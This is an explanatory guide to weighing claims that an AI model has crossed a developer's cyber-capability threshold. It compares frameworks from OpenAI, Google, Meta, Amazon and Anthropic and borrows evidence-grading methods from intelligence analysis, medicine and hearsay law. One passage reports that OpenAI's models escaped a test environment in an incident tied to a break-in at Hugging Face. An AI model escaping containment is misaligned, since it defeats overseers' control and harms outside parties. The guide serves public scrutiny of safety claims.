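# How to judge claims that an AI model has crossed a cyber-capability threshold

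## What a cyber-capability threshold is and what it means to cross one

A cyber-capability threshold is a level of hacking ability that an AI developer defines in advance. If a model reaches it, the developer must apply stronger safeguards to that model. The largest developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, and they decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. A developer's formal statement of where a model stands relative to a threshold is called a determination.

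A company may say that a model has crossed a threshold, or only that it cannot rule this out. OpenAI made both statements about the same model within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its framework. Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that staff could no longer be confident it was below the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Anyone who wrote in August that OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical misreported the company's statement, even though OpenAI did announce that finding in September.

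### Why developers set thresholds, and what follows from crossing one

A company writes a threshold down early to settle what a dangerous ability would look like, and what the company would then have to do, before it has a finished model and a launch date. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the idea to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on such documents.

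OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its levels to "severe harm", meaning harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model is High if it significantly expands existing ways of causing such harm, and Critical if it creates a new way with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and must protect the model from theft. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model.

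Google's cyber level mainly affects a product's release, and it carries lighter duties than OpenAI's Critical level, which can stop a training run. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches the cyber level needs tighter security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before external release. For misuse risks such as hacking, the review of deployment safeguards applies only to external release, so Google can keep training the model and using it internally without that review.

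Neither company treats crossing a threshold as a ban on release. OpenAI released Astra as GPT‑6 Astra two days after designating it Critical, because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The judgement about safeguards is separate from the one about capability, so a person can accept either and doubt the other.

### The wordings compared

Threshold definitions use a few security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what it should not, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists. An N-day is a disclosed flaw that not everyone has patched. Attackers often have to combine several exploits into a chain. For example, they may need one to run code inside a browser, another to break out of the sandbox (the sealed area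 where a browser keeps untrusted code), and perhaps a third for privilege escalation, which means moving from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. A hardened target is a system with current patches and its production defences switched on. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

The table condenses the thresholds. The wording for Meta and Amazon comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published on 13 February 2026. The report gives the thresholds as they stood in January.

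| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Where the wording stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Framework of April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical | *Either* find zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with tools but no human help; *or* devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | Framework of April 2025; OpenAI restated both conditions in September 2026 |
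| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Framework of April 2026 |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, automatically and from start to finish | January 2026 |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploit them reliably before defenders can patch | January 2026 |
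| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | January 2026 |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities, and automate their exploitation | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, "cyber operations" | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example with new zero-day exploit chains or complex malware | In the Forum's list for January 2026; not in the threshold table of Anthropic's current policy |

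A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by satisfying either of two conditions, so saying that it "meets Critical" leaves unclear which one it met. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the Astra finding described a model that finds unknown flaws and exploits them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. This is a loose version of the zero-day condition, because it omits the requirement for exploits of all severity levels, and "well-protected" systems are not necessarily "critical" ones. The explanation doesn't cover the other condition, a whole attack from a single broad goal. Anyone checking the claim should use the framework's wording, which is harder to satisfy than the explanation.

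In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would probably update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It was rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but two weeks later it judged Astra against the 2025 conditions. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it now wants before large training runs. A future claim that a model is "Critical" may therefore use a different definition from the one Astra met, so any comparison between the two should include the date of the framework.

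Google also sets an alert threshold below the level, and the two are easy to confuse. The alert threshold is meant to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response. If the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

In April 2026, Google also added "Tracked Capability Levels", lower levels meant to catch significant risks that fall short of severe ones. The company's own summary, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), places them only "in certain domains", which do not include cyber. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). For cyber, Google has a single level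 and the alert threshold beneath it.

### Whether Anthropic has a cyber threshold

On a quick reading, the Anthropic entry in the Forum's table looks like a threshold in the same sense as OpenAI's. The entry links to an older version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with a substantially new one on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum's report came out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has a table of thresholds with two rows on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one on the automation of research, but none on cyber. Hacking skill might bear on the row about misaligned systems, since that row is about sabotage, but the row doesn't specify a level of hacking ability. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. So a claim that a Claude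 model has "crossed Anthropic's cyber threshold" does not currently refer to any threshold in the policy.

Even the thresholds Anthropic does have are less firm than the word suggests. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

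Anthropic does take precautions against cyber misuse. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and security professionals can apply for looser access in three tiers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in late November the company delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. These costly steps are some evidence that Anthropic thinks its models are dangerous in the wrong hands. They can't be evidence that a model crossed a formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic had no such threshold when it took them.

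### Why "crossed a threshold" has no common meaning

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus around two ideas: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks with no human involved. This seems a fair description of what developers worry about, but it overstates how closely their thresholds match. OpenAI's Critical conditions don't mention novices. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive work. Google's depends on expected harm in the world, which no test of a model measures directly. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, one of which involves scams.

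Companies can use the same word for different levels of capability. A model can reach Microsoft's Critical level by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to find and exploit them on its own. Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" whatever the risk.

Suppose a model can take over a fully patched company network on its own, by stealing login sessions and abusing legitimate permissions, but has never found a zero-day. It has reached Meta's Cyber 1 and almost certainly OpenAI's High, but not Meta's Cyber 2 or Amazon's threshold, which both require finding new vulnerabilities. It doesn't meet OpenAI's zero-day condition for Critical, but it may meet the other condition, depending on whether its methods count as "novel" and the network as "hardened". Whether it has reached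 Google's level depends on an estimate of harm. Anthropic's policy has no such threshold to cross. A headline saying the model had "crossed a cyber threshold" would therefore be true but uninformative.

The Forum acknowledges that the wording of thresholds leaves much to judgement. Several frameworks describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum says developers have to decide case by case what those words mean. It finds limited agreement on what counts as a security "best practice", which affects every threshold that mentions a well-defended target. It also leaves open how much evidence a developer needs before declaring a threshold crossed, which combination of tests would be enough, and how test scores translate into risk. It advises developers to combine several evaluations and judge them as a whole. That is sensible, but two competent teams could still reach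 different conclusions from the same results and the same wording.

### The grades of determination

OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high test score alone does not mean the model has crossed it. Staff first run automated tests with "indicative" scores fixed in advance. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as testing by human experts. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

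Cyber-capability tests involve some specialized terms. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts, computing budget and settings to bring out a model's full ability. Contamination is the presence of the test problems or their answers in the model's training data, which can inflate its score.

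From weakest to strongest, a developer can make four kinds of statement about a model and a threshold.

A finding of *below* means the developer has concluded that the model has not reached the level. This conclusion depends on the quality of the elicitation, because a model that failed with poor tools might succeed with better ones. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The finding is also meaningful only if it names the level. OpenAI assessed Astra's predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, as below Critical but at High.

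A model reaches an *alert level* when its test results trigger a warning that the developer deliberately set below the threshold. Google's alert thresholds are the clearest example, and OpenAI's indicative scores serve a similar purpose. The developer then knows that the model needs a closer look, but the model may still be some distance from the threshold.

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold has looked and is no longer confident that the model is below it. If the developer then treats the model as over the threshold without finding that it is, it has made a precautionary determination. OpenAI did this with Astra on 7 August, when it tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Later evidence can hardly refute a "cannot rule out" statement. Even if further tests had shown that Astra was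 well below the Critical threshold, it would still have been true that in August OpenAI could not rule it out.

A developer that says its model *meets* the threshold is asserting that the model has the ability in the definition. Of the four claims, this is the only one that better testing could show to overstate what the model can do, so it needs evidence that bears on the definition's terms. OpenAI based its September finding on benchmarks and on expert-led attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

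The grade a developer chooses also affects what it must do. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must add safeguards during development even if it only forecasts that a model will reach Critical. A precautionary determination can trigger nearly everything that a firm one does, so a large response does not show that the developer has firmly concluded that the model has crossed the threshold.

A qualifying word can change what a company is claiming about a threshold, and readers easily miss it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had "determined" that Astra "may" have a critical level of cyber capability. A reader who misses "may" would mistake this for the finding OpenAI made two weeks later, in September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI refers to the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, in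 February. That phrase fits a precautionary determination as well as a positive one, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding.

Phrases such as "step change", "watershed" and "most capable yet" are not determinations, even weak ones, because no framework defines them and no test could show that a model had fallen short of one. They appear in launch posts, headlines and leaked drafts like the one about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, often beside a formal statement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, describes the model in a single sentence as "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" and as meeting the Critical threshold. The first description would be true of almost any good new model, while the second commits OpenAI to a definition that outsiders can look up.

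Press reports can also confuse capability with risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's finding was about capability. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards had reduced the risk enough to permit a release. That view may be too optimistic, but it is close to the opposite of what "critical risk" conveys.

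### The documents in which claims arrive

A primary document is a text issued by the body whose act, test or decision it describes. Claims about thresholds have five main kinds of primary document, and readers who can identify the kind will know roughly what to expect from it.

The framework contains the definitions and the duties, but nothing about any particular new model. Some companies have more than one framework. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. The newer document describes how the company's practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). It covers "cyber offense", but OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The phrase "under OpenAI's framework" is therefore slightly ambiguous, but for the Astra determination it means the Preparedness Framework.

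An announcement is a short public statement, usually a blog post, and is often where a determination first appears. OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September are examples. In an announcement, the company gives the conclusion and chooses which evidence to include.

A system card is the long document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It is normally the best place to find out which tests the developer ran and how. Developers can revise a card after publication, so anyone citing one should note the version's date. For example, OpenAI (2026) lists dated revisions in the GPT‑6 Astra card, including an appendix added on 29 September about a set of always-on agents. Anthropic also publishes a related document. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from its models, including some it has not released, threat by threat.

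A technical post is a company research team's account of an experiment or discovery, such as a set of flaws a model found in real software. It tends to cover its subject in more detail than a system card does, and it does not have to include a determination.

An evaluator's report comes from an organisation outside the developer that ran its own tests on the model. It is a primary document for those tests, but not for the decision on whether the model has crossed a threshold, which only the developer makes under every framework described here.

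## Five questions for grading any piece of evidence

Two system cards can differ greatly in credibility, and so can two leaked drafts. Five questions help to grade each item. Is it authentic? How directly does it address the threshold as worded? How independent is its source? Can other people check it? What does the source stand to lose if the evidence is wrong?

It helps to ask such questions separately, as military intelligence analysts do. NATO members grade reports with a two-character code, often called the Admiralty system. A letter from A to E grades the source's record, from completely reliable to unreliable, and F means that the source has too little history to judge. A number from 1 to 5 grades the content, from confirmed to improbable, and 6 means that nobody can yet assess it. Analysts assign the letter and the number independently, so that their trust in a source does not raise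 the grade of what it reported. If an anonymous account posted an exploit and several people ran it successfully, the report would get F1. If a developer with a good record inferred a capability from one ambiguous test, the report might get B3. If a reader called both "fairly credible", nobody could tell whether to look for a better source or a better test.

The code does not cover relevance. A report can be true and come from an excellent source but still have little to do with the threshold. Medical researchers have worked in detail on how to judge relevance, and lawyers have long thought about why people misreport things.

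### Is it authentic?

A piece of evidence is authentic if its source, version and date are what they appear to be. A genuine document can mislead as badly as a forgery if readers mistake its status, for example if they rely on a system card that the developer has since revised or a draft that the company never issued.

American courts generally refuse hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. In the Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor listed the dangers. The speaker might be lying, might have misperceived the events or might misremember them, and the listener might misunderstand the words or take them out of context. Each retelling adds to these dangers. A news story about a leaked draft about a test involves a tester, a drafter and a reporter. Any of them can introduce an error, and those later in the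 chain can repeat earlier errors in good faith. That is the main reason to go back to the primary document.

A leaked draft that proves genuine, like the one about Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to classify. *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists several kinds of statement that a litigant can use against an opposing party, including one that the party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" and one by the party's employee on a matter within the scope of the job. A leaked launch post would probably fit the second description but not the first. The distinction also matters outside court. The draft is decent evidence that someone whose job was to describe the model thought the claim worth proposing, but much weaker evidence that the company had made a determination, because people expect to revise drafts.

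### How directly does it bear on the threshold?

Doctors who write treatment guidelines often find that the available studies don't match the patients they have in mind. Many use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence. The mismatch can be in the population, the intervention, the comparison or the outcome.

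These carry over to hacking fairly well. The population is the set of systems under attack. The intervention is the model, together with its tools, computing budget and safeguards. The comparison is what attackers could do without the model, and the outcome is a working exploit or a completed attack. Which of them matters depends on the threshold. If a model exploits a flaw that existing tools would have exploited just as easily, that does little to show that the model has reached Google's level, which depends on added harm compared with a world without generative AI. It may still count towards OpenAI's Critical level, which is defined by what the model can do, without any comparison.

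Guyatt and colleagues worry most about outcomes. Medical trials often measure a surrogate, a convenient stand-in for the outcome patients care about, and treatments that improve the surrogate often disappoint on the real outcome. In trials of patients with kidney disease, Guyatt and colleagues would lower the certainty of evidence by one level if bone density stood in for fractures, and by two levels if the surrogate was calcium and phosphate metabolism, which is further removed from fractures. Scores on capture-the-flag tasks and counts of the bugs a model has reported are also surrogates.

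The rater has to judge whether a mismatch would probably change the result, and mark the evidence down only if it would. In medicine, differences between patients usually don't change the result. A test on a company network in Ohio is a good guide to a similar network in Leeds, but a test on an unpatched network is a poor guide to a patched one, because patching is what the attacker has to overcome. Evidence can also become indirect with age. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, but once the omicron variant had replaced the earlier virus, a guideline panel treated the same trials as very indirect evidence and recommended against the drugs. An exploit against last year's browser may likewise be only indirect evidence about attacks on the current version.

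Evidence is hard to grade when a model refuses to attack. Suppose testers leave its safeguards on, it declines half the tasks, and its score is low. A similar problem arises in a trial that Guyatt and colleagues describe of nortriptyline, a drug meant to help people stop smoking. Only 59% of the treatment group were still taking the drug after four weeks. The trial was therefore poor evidence of what the drug does for people who take it, though it might be direct evidence of what happens when a health service offers it. These two effects can differ widely. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants, an invitation to colonoscopy screening reduced the relative risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, while an analysis of the Norwegian participants put the reduction at 45% for people who attended.

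A test with safeguards on is direct evidence about the product that customers will use, but indirect evidence about capability, which is what a threshold describes. A developer that cites a refusing model's low score to show that the model is below a threshold is using evidence about the product to answer a question about capability.

The direction in which a flaw biases the result also matters. In cancer trials that compared the drug sunitinib with an older treatment, some patients in the older group later switched to sunitinib or a related drug. This could only have narrowed the gap between the groups, and sunitinib still did better, so the reviewers did not need to mark the finding down. By the same reasoning, refusals, poor tools or a short time limit are grounds for discounting a model's failure but not its success.

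People who learn to spot indirectness in evidence can end up dismissing all of it. Guyatt and colleagues warn against this because even indirect evidence of very low certainty is a better basis for a decision than no evidence.

### How independent is the source?

A source is independent to the degree that it could have reached a different answer from the developer and was free to publish it. An evaluator that designs its own tasks but needs the developer's permission to publish meets only the first condition. If the developer allows only favourable reports to be published, those reports will be misleading as a set even though each one is accurate.

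Financial and employment ties are harder to judge, but independence matters most for claims that are hardest to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and that a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. A reader might reasonably weigh those ties when considering the report's recommendations on how the state should treat these companies. They matter much less for its description of what the law requires, because anyone can read the law.

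Sources also need to be independent of each other. A short calculation shows how much this can matter, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured for any real model.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The corresponding probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

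Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model meets a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a draft leaks in which the company describes the model as over the threshold. If such a draft would surface 30% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

Five news articles then report on the draft and nothing else. Once the draft is public, those articles would appear whether or not the model is over the threshold, so their ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 43%. A reader who sees only the articles and treats each as separate evidence with a ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by 3 five times and arrives at 98%.

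| What the reader counts | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/4 = 0.25 | 20% |
| The draft | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| The draft and five articles repeating it | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 43% |
| The five articles, mistaken for independent evidence | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 60.75 | 98% |
| The draft and an outside test with a ratio of 6 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 | 82% |
| The draft and an outside test with a ratio of only 2 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 60% |

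The last row covers a common case in which an outside evaluator runs a test using the developer's own tasks or tools. Any flaw in those affects both sets of results, so the test adds some evidence, but less than it seems to. Outsiders can seldom tell how much less, because they'd need to know exactly what the two teams shared. In every row, each new ratio has to take account of the evidence the reader has already counted.

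Reporters can add evidence. If a reporter gets the company to confirm that the draft is genuine, that removes a doubt that the ratio of 3 didn't account for. Test results that a reporter obtains from a different team count as a new item of evidence.

The starting figure also makes a large difference, so two readers who agree about every piece of evidence can still disagree about the claim. With the draft and the stronger outside test, a reader who began at 5% ends at 49%, and one who began at 50% ends at 95%.

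American intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary for results like these. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, assigns terms to seven bands of probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. The five articles contain one new fact, that the draft exists, which leaves the claim "unlikely" on this scale. A reader who counted each article as separate evidence would call it "almost certain".

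The directive also forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is about the event, while confidence is about the basis for the judgement. On the table's numbers, the model is very likely (82%) over the threshold, but confidence in that judgement should be low because the ratios are made up. According to a study from the National Intelligence University, the directive did not define its confidence levels, and agencies drew the lines inconsistently. A company's report of "high confidence" is therefore about as informative as the reasons given for it.

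### Can other people check it?

The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence said witnesses should ideally testify under oath, in person, and subject to cross-examination. It noted that modern discussion of the hearsay rule emphasises cross-examination most. A company's blog post meets none of these conditions. The nearest substitute is to publish enough detail for a sceptic to find any mistakes.

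In medicine, a poor description is itself a reason to mark evidence down. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of cardiac rehabilitation, where the programmes in published trials were so badly described that hospitals ended up running something different from what had worked. Reports about hacking ability can have the same fault. A reader needs to know which version of the model the testers used, what tools it had, how many attempts it made, which version of the target it attacked and how much help people gave it. Human help can decide whether a result meets a threshold, since OpenAI's zero-day condition for Critical excludes it. A report that a model "found" a flaw is therefore hard to use if it leaves out that an engineer first pointed the model at the right file.

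ICD 203 usefully requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and to say what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. In a hypothetical case, "the model exploited three of ten targets" is information, which other people might be able to reproduce. "The targets resemble critical systems" is an assumption, and "the model meets the threshold" is a judgement that depends on both. A developer might document the information very thoroughly but barely defend the assumption, and a long system card can make that hard to notice.

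Publishing a working exploit for an unpatched flaw would help criminals, so a responsible company often can't release the most direct evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lets a developer redact its required safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what sort of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something was removed, and an investigator may later be able to read it.

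Evidence that nobody outside can check should count for less, but it should still count. The advisory committee notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence take this view of hearsay. They say that much evidence given without the three conditions is better than much that meets them, and that when the only alternative is no evidence at all, "only clear folly" would dictate always doing without it.

### What does the source lose if it is wrong?

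Courts admit some hearsay, including statements against interest. The Federal Rules describe these as statements so contrary to the speaker's financial interests, or so likely to expose the speaker to liability, that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them. The drafters assumed that people don't say things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

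A developer's admission that its product is dangerous may also seem credible, because companies normally call their products safe. Such an admission can hurt the company. When OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it had to tighten security and pause some of its own work on the model. Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, in an incident that also involved a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, a multistate letter issued through the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. At the end of September, California's attorney general served the company with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*,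 2026).

A claim of danger can also help the company that makes it. It advertises the model, since customers may infer that a system able to break into hardened targets is also very good at ordinary programming. It gives the company a respectable reason to sell to only a few customers. It can also support regulation that established companies can more easily afford to comply with than their rivals.

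Prominent people have made the accusation about regulation. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that the California law it had supported spared small firms. The record partly supports his second point. Developers making less than $500 million face a less stringent transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

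Calls for regulation do little to settle the argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in September 2026 for federal regulation and for government help with a treaty with China to slow AI development (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An executive might do that out of sincere alarm or to shape the rules.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson* suggests a better way to handle mixed motives. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's car. Harris admitted to transporting the drugs and told an agent that they belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of such a confession that are damaging to the speaker on their own. Blaming Williamson did Harris little harm and might have earned him a shorter sentence. O'Connor wrote that mixing falsehood with truth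 is one of the most effective ways to lie, especially when the truth is damaging to the speaker. Harris's first account had included a Cuban supplier and a delivery to a dumpster, both of which he later admitted he had made up.

A reader can split a developer's announcement in the same way. "Our model meets the top threshold" may be against the company's interest, but "Our safeguards make it safe to release" plainly serves that interest and is no more credible for appearing beside the admission. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four members of the Court, went further than O'Connor and would have excluded the whole confession, because Harris had been caught red-handed and the damaging parts were too closely entwined with the self-serving ones. The admissions in a launch post may be just as hard to separate from its self-serving claims, and they show less candour if outsiders could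 already see the ability.

Much of the dispute is about how often a developer would announce that a model had crossed a threshold when it hadn't. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer would make the announcement 90% of the time when it was true. If the developer would also make it 30% of the time when it was false, because claims of danger attract customers, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a reader who started out 20% confident in the claim should end up 43% confident. If a false announcement would hurt the developer so much that it would make one only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and the reader should end up 69% confident. The advertising theory can therefore make an announcement much weaker evidence without making it worthless.

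What the company gives up is a better guide to these figures than its tone. It gives up nothing by using a phrase like "step change", and would probably use one either way. A formal finding against a published definition is riskier, because it triggers duties and later tests can contradict it. A pause or a delayed release is better evidence still, since the company loses time and money. But OpenAI released Astra two days after calling it Critical, so it may have given up less by making that finding than the name of the level suggests.

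The advertising theory also implies that a developer deserves extra credit for finding its model below a threshold, because that finding goes against its interest in making the model sound dangerous. But the finding also spares the developer the cost of stronger safeguards. Both incentives are probably real, and which one is stronger will depend on the company, the model and the timing.

None of this reasoning protects against honest mistakes, because a research team can be sincerely frightened by a test it has misread. In criminal cases, the amended Rule 804 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (*Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*) now requires judges to look beyond the speaker's sincerity. When they decide whether to trust a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability, they must also consider any evidence that supports or undermines it.

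### What legal duties add

A law against false statements discourages lying, at least in theory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Section 22757.12 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

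According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Hacking counts only if the model carries out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. A false claim about how much a model helps human hackers might therefore fall outside the ban on misleading statements about risk. It could still fall under the ban on misleading statements about the framework if the company said it had assessed the model as its framework requires.

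Large developers are liable for unlawful statements, among other failures, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million while considering the bill, according to the Assembly's analysis, and added the good-faith exemption. A million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, so the prospect of an investigation in which staff must hand over internal documents is probably the stronger deterrent.

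The duty to publish may help readers more than the ban on misleading statements, which a company can obey by saying nothing. A large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card, and anyone can check whether they are missing.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has worked in roughly this way. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In September the group alleged at least three violations. OpenAI's newer governance framework commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier for cyber offence and three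 other dangers, but Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for Astra and two earlier releases. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by writing vaguer rules, which would also make its determinations harder to judge.

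State governments have also sued over safety claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing the company of downplaying the risks of ChatGPT (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). California filed its own suit in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the suit as an accusation of "deceptive safety claims". Filing a suit does not prove its allegations. A case about a hacking incident is also not necessarily a case under SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack.

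Both suits accuse OpenAI of making its products seem safer than they were, not of exaggerating what a model can do. If that pattern holds, legal risk is a reason to trust a company's safety reassurances a little more, because false ones could get it sued. It does much less to support claims that a model is powerful or dangerous.

Regulators can see some evidence that the public can't. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models, including their evaluations and why they consider the risks acceptable. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers take a bigger risk by misleading a regulator than by misleading a reader, but the existence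 of a report that outsiders can't read is weak evidence for any particular claim about its contents.

US securities law also lets investors sue a company that sells shares to the public over a materially false statement in the document that registers the shares, and the company can be liable even if it did not intend to deceive. Investors can also sue over material facts left out, so lawyers fill these documents with things that might go wrong. A warning that a company's models "could" enable cyberattacks is therefore almost no evidence of what any of them can do. A dated statement that the company has determined that a named model meets a named threshold is much stronger evidence, because it is specific enough to be false.

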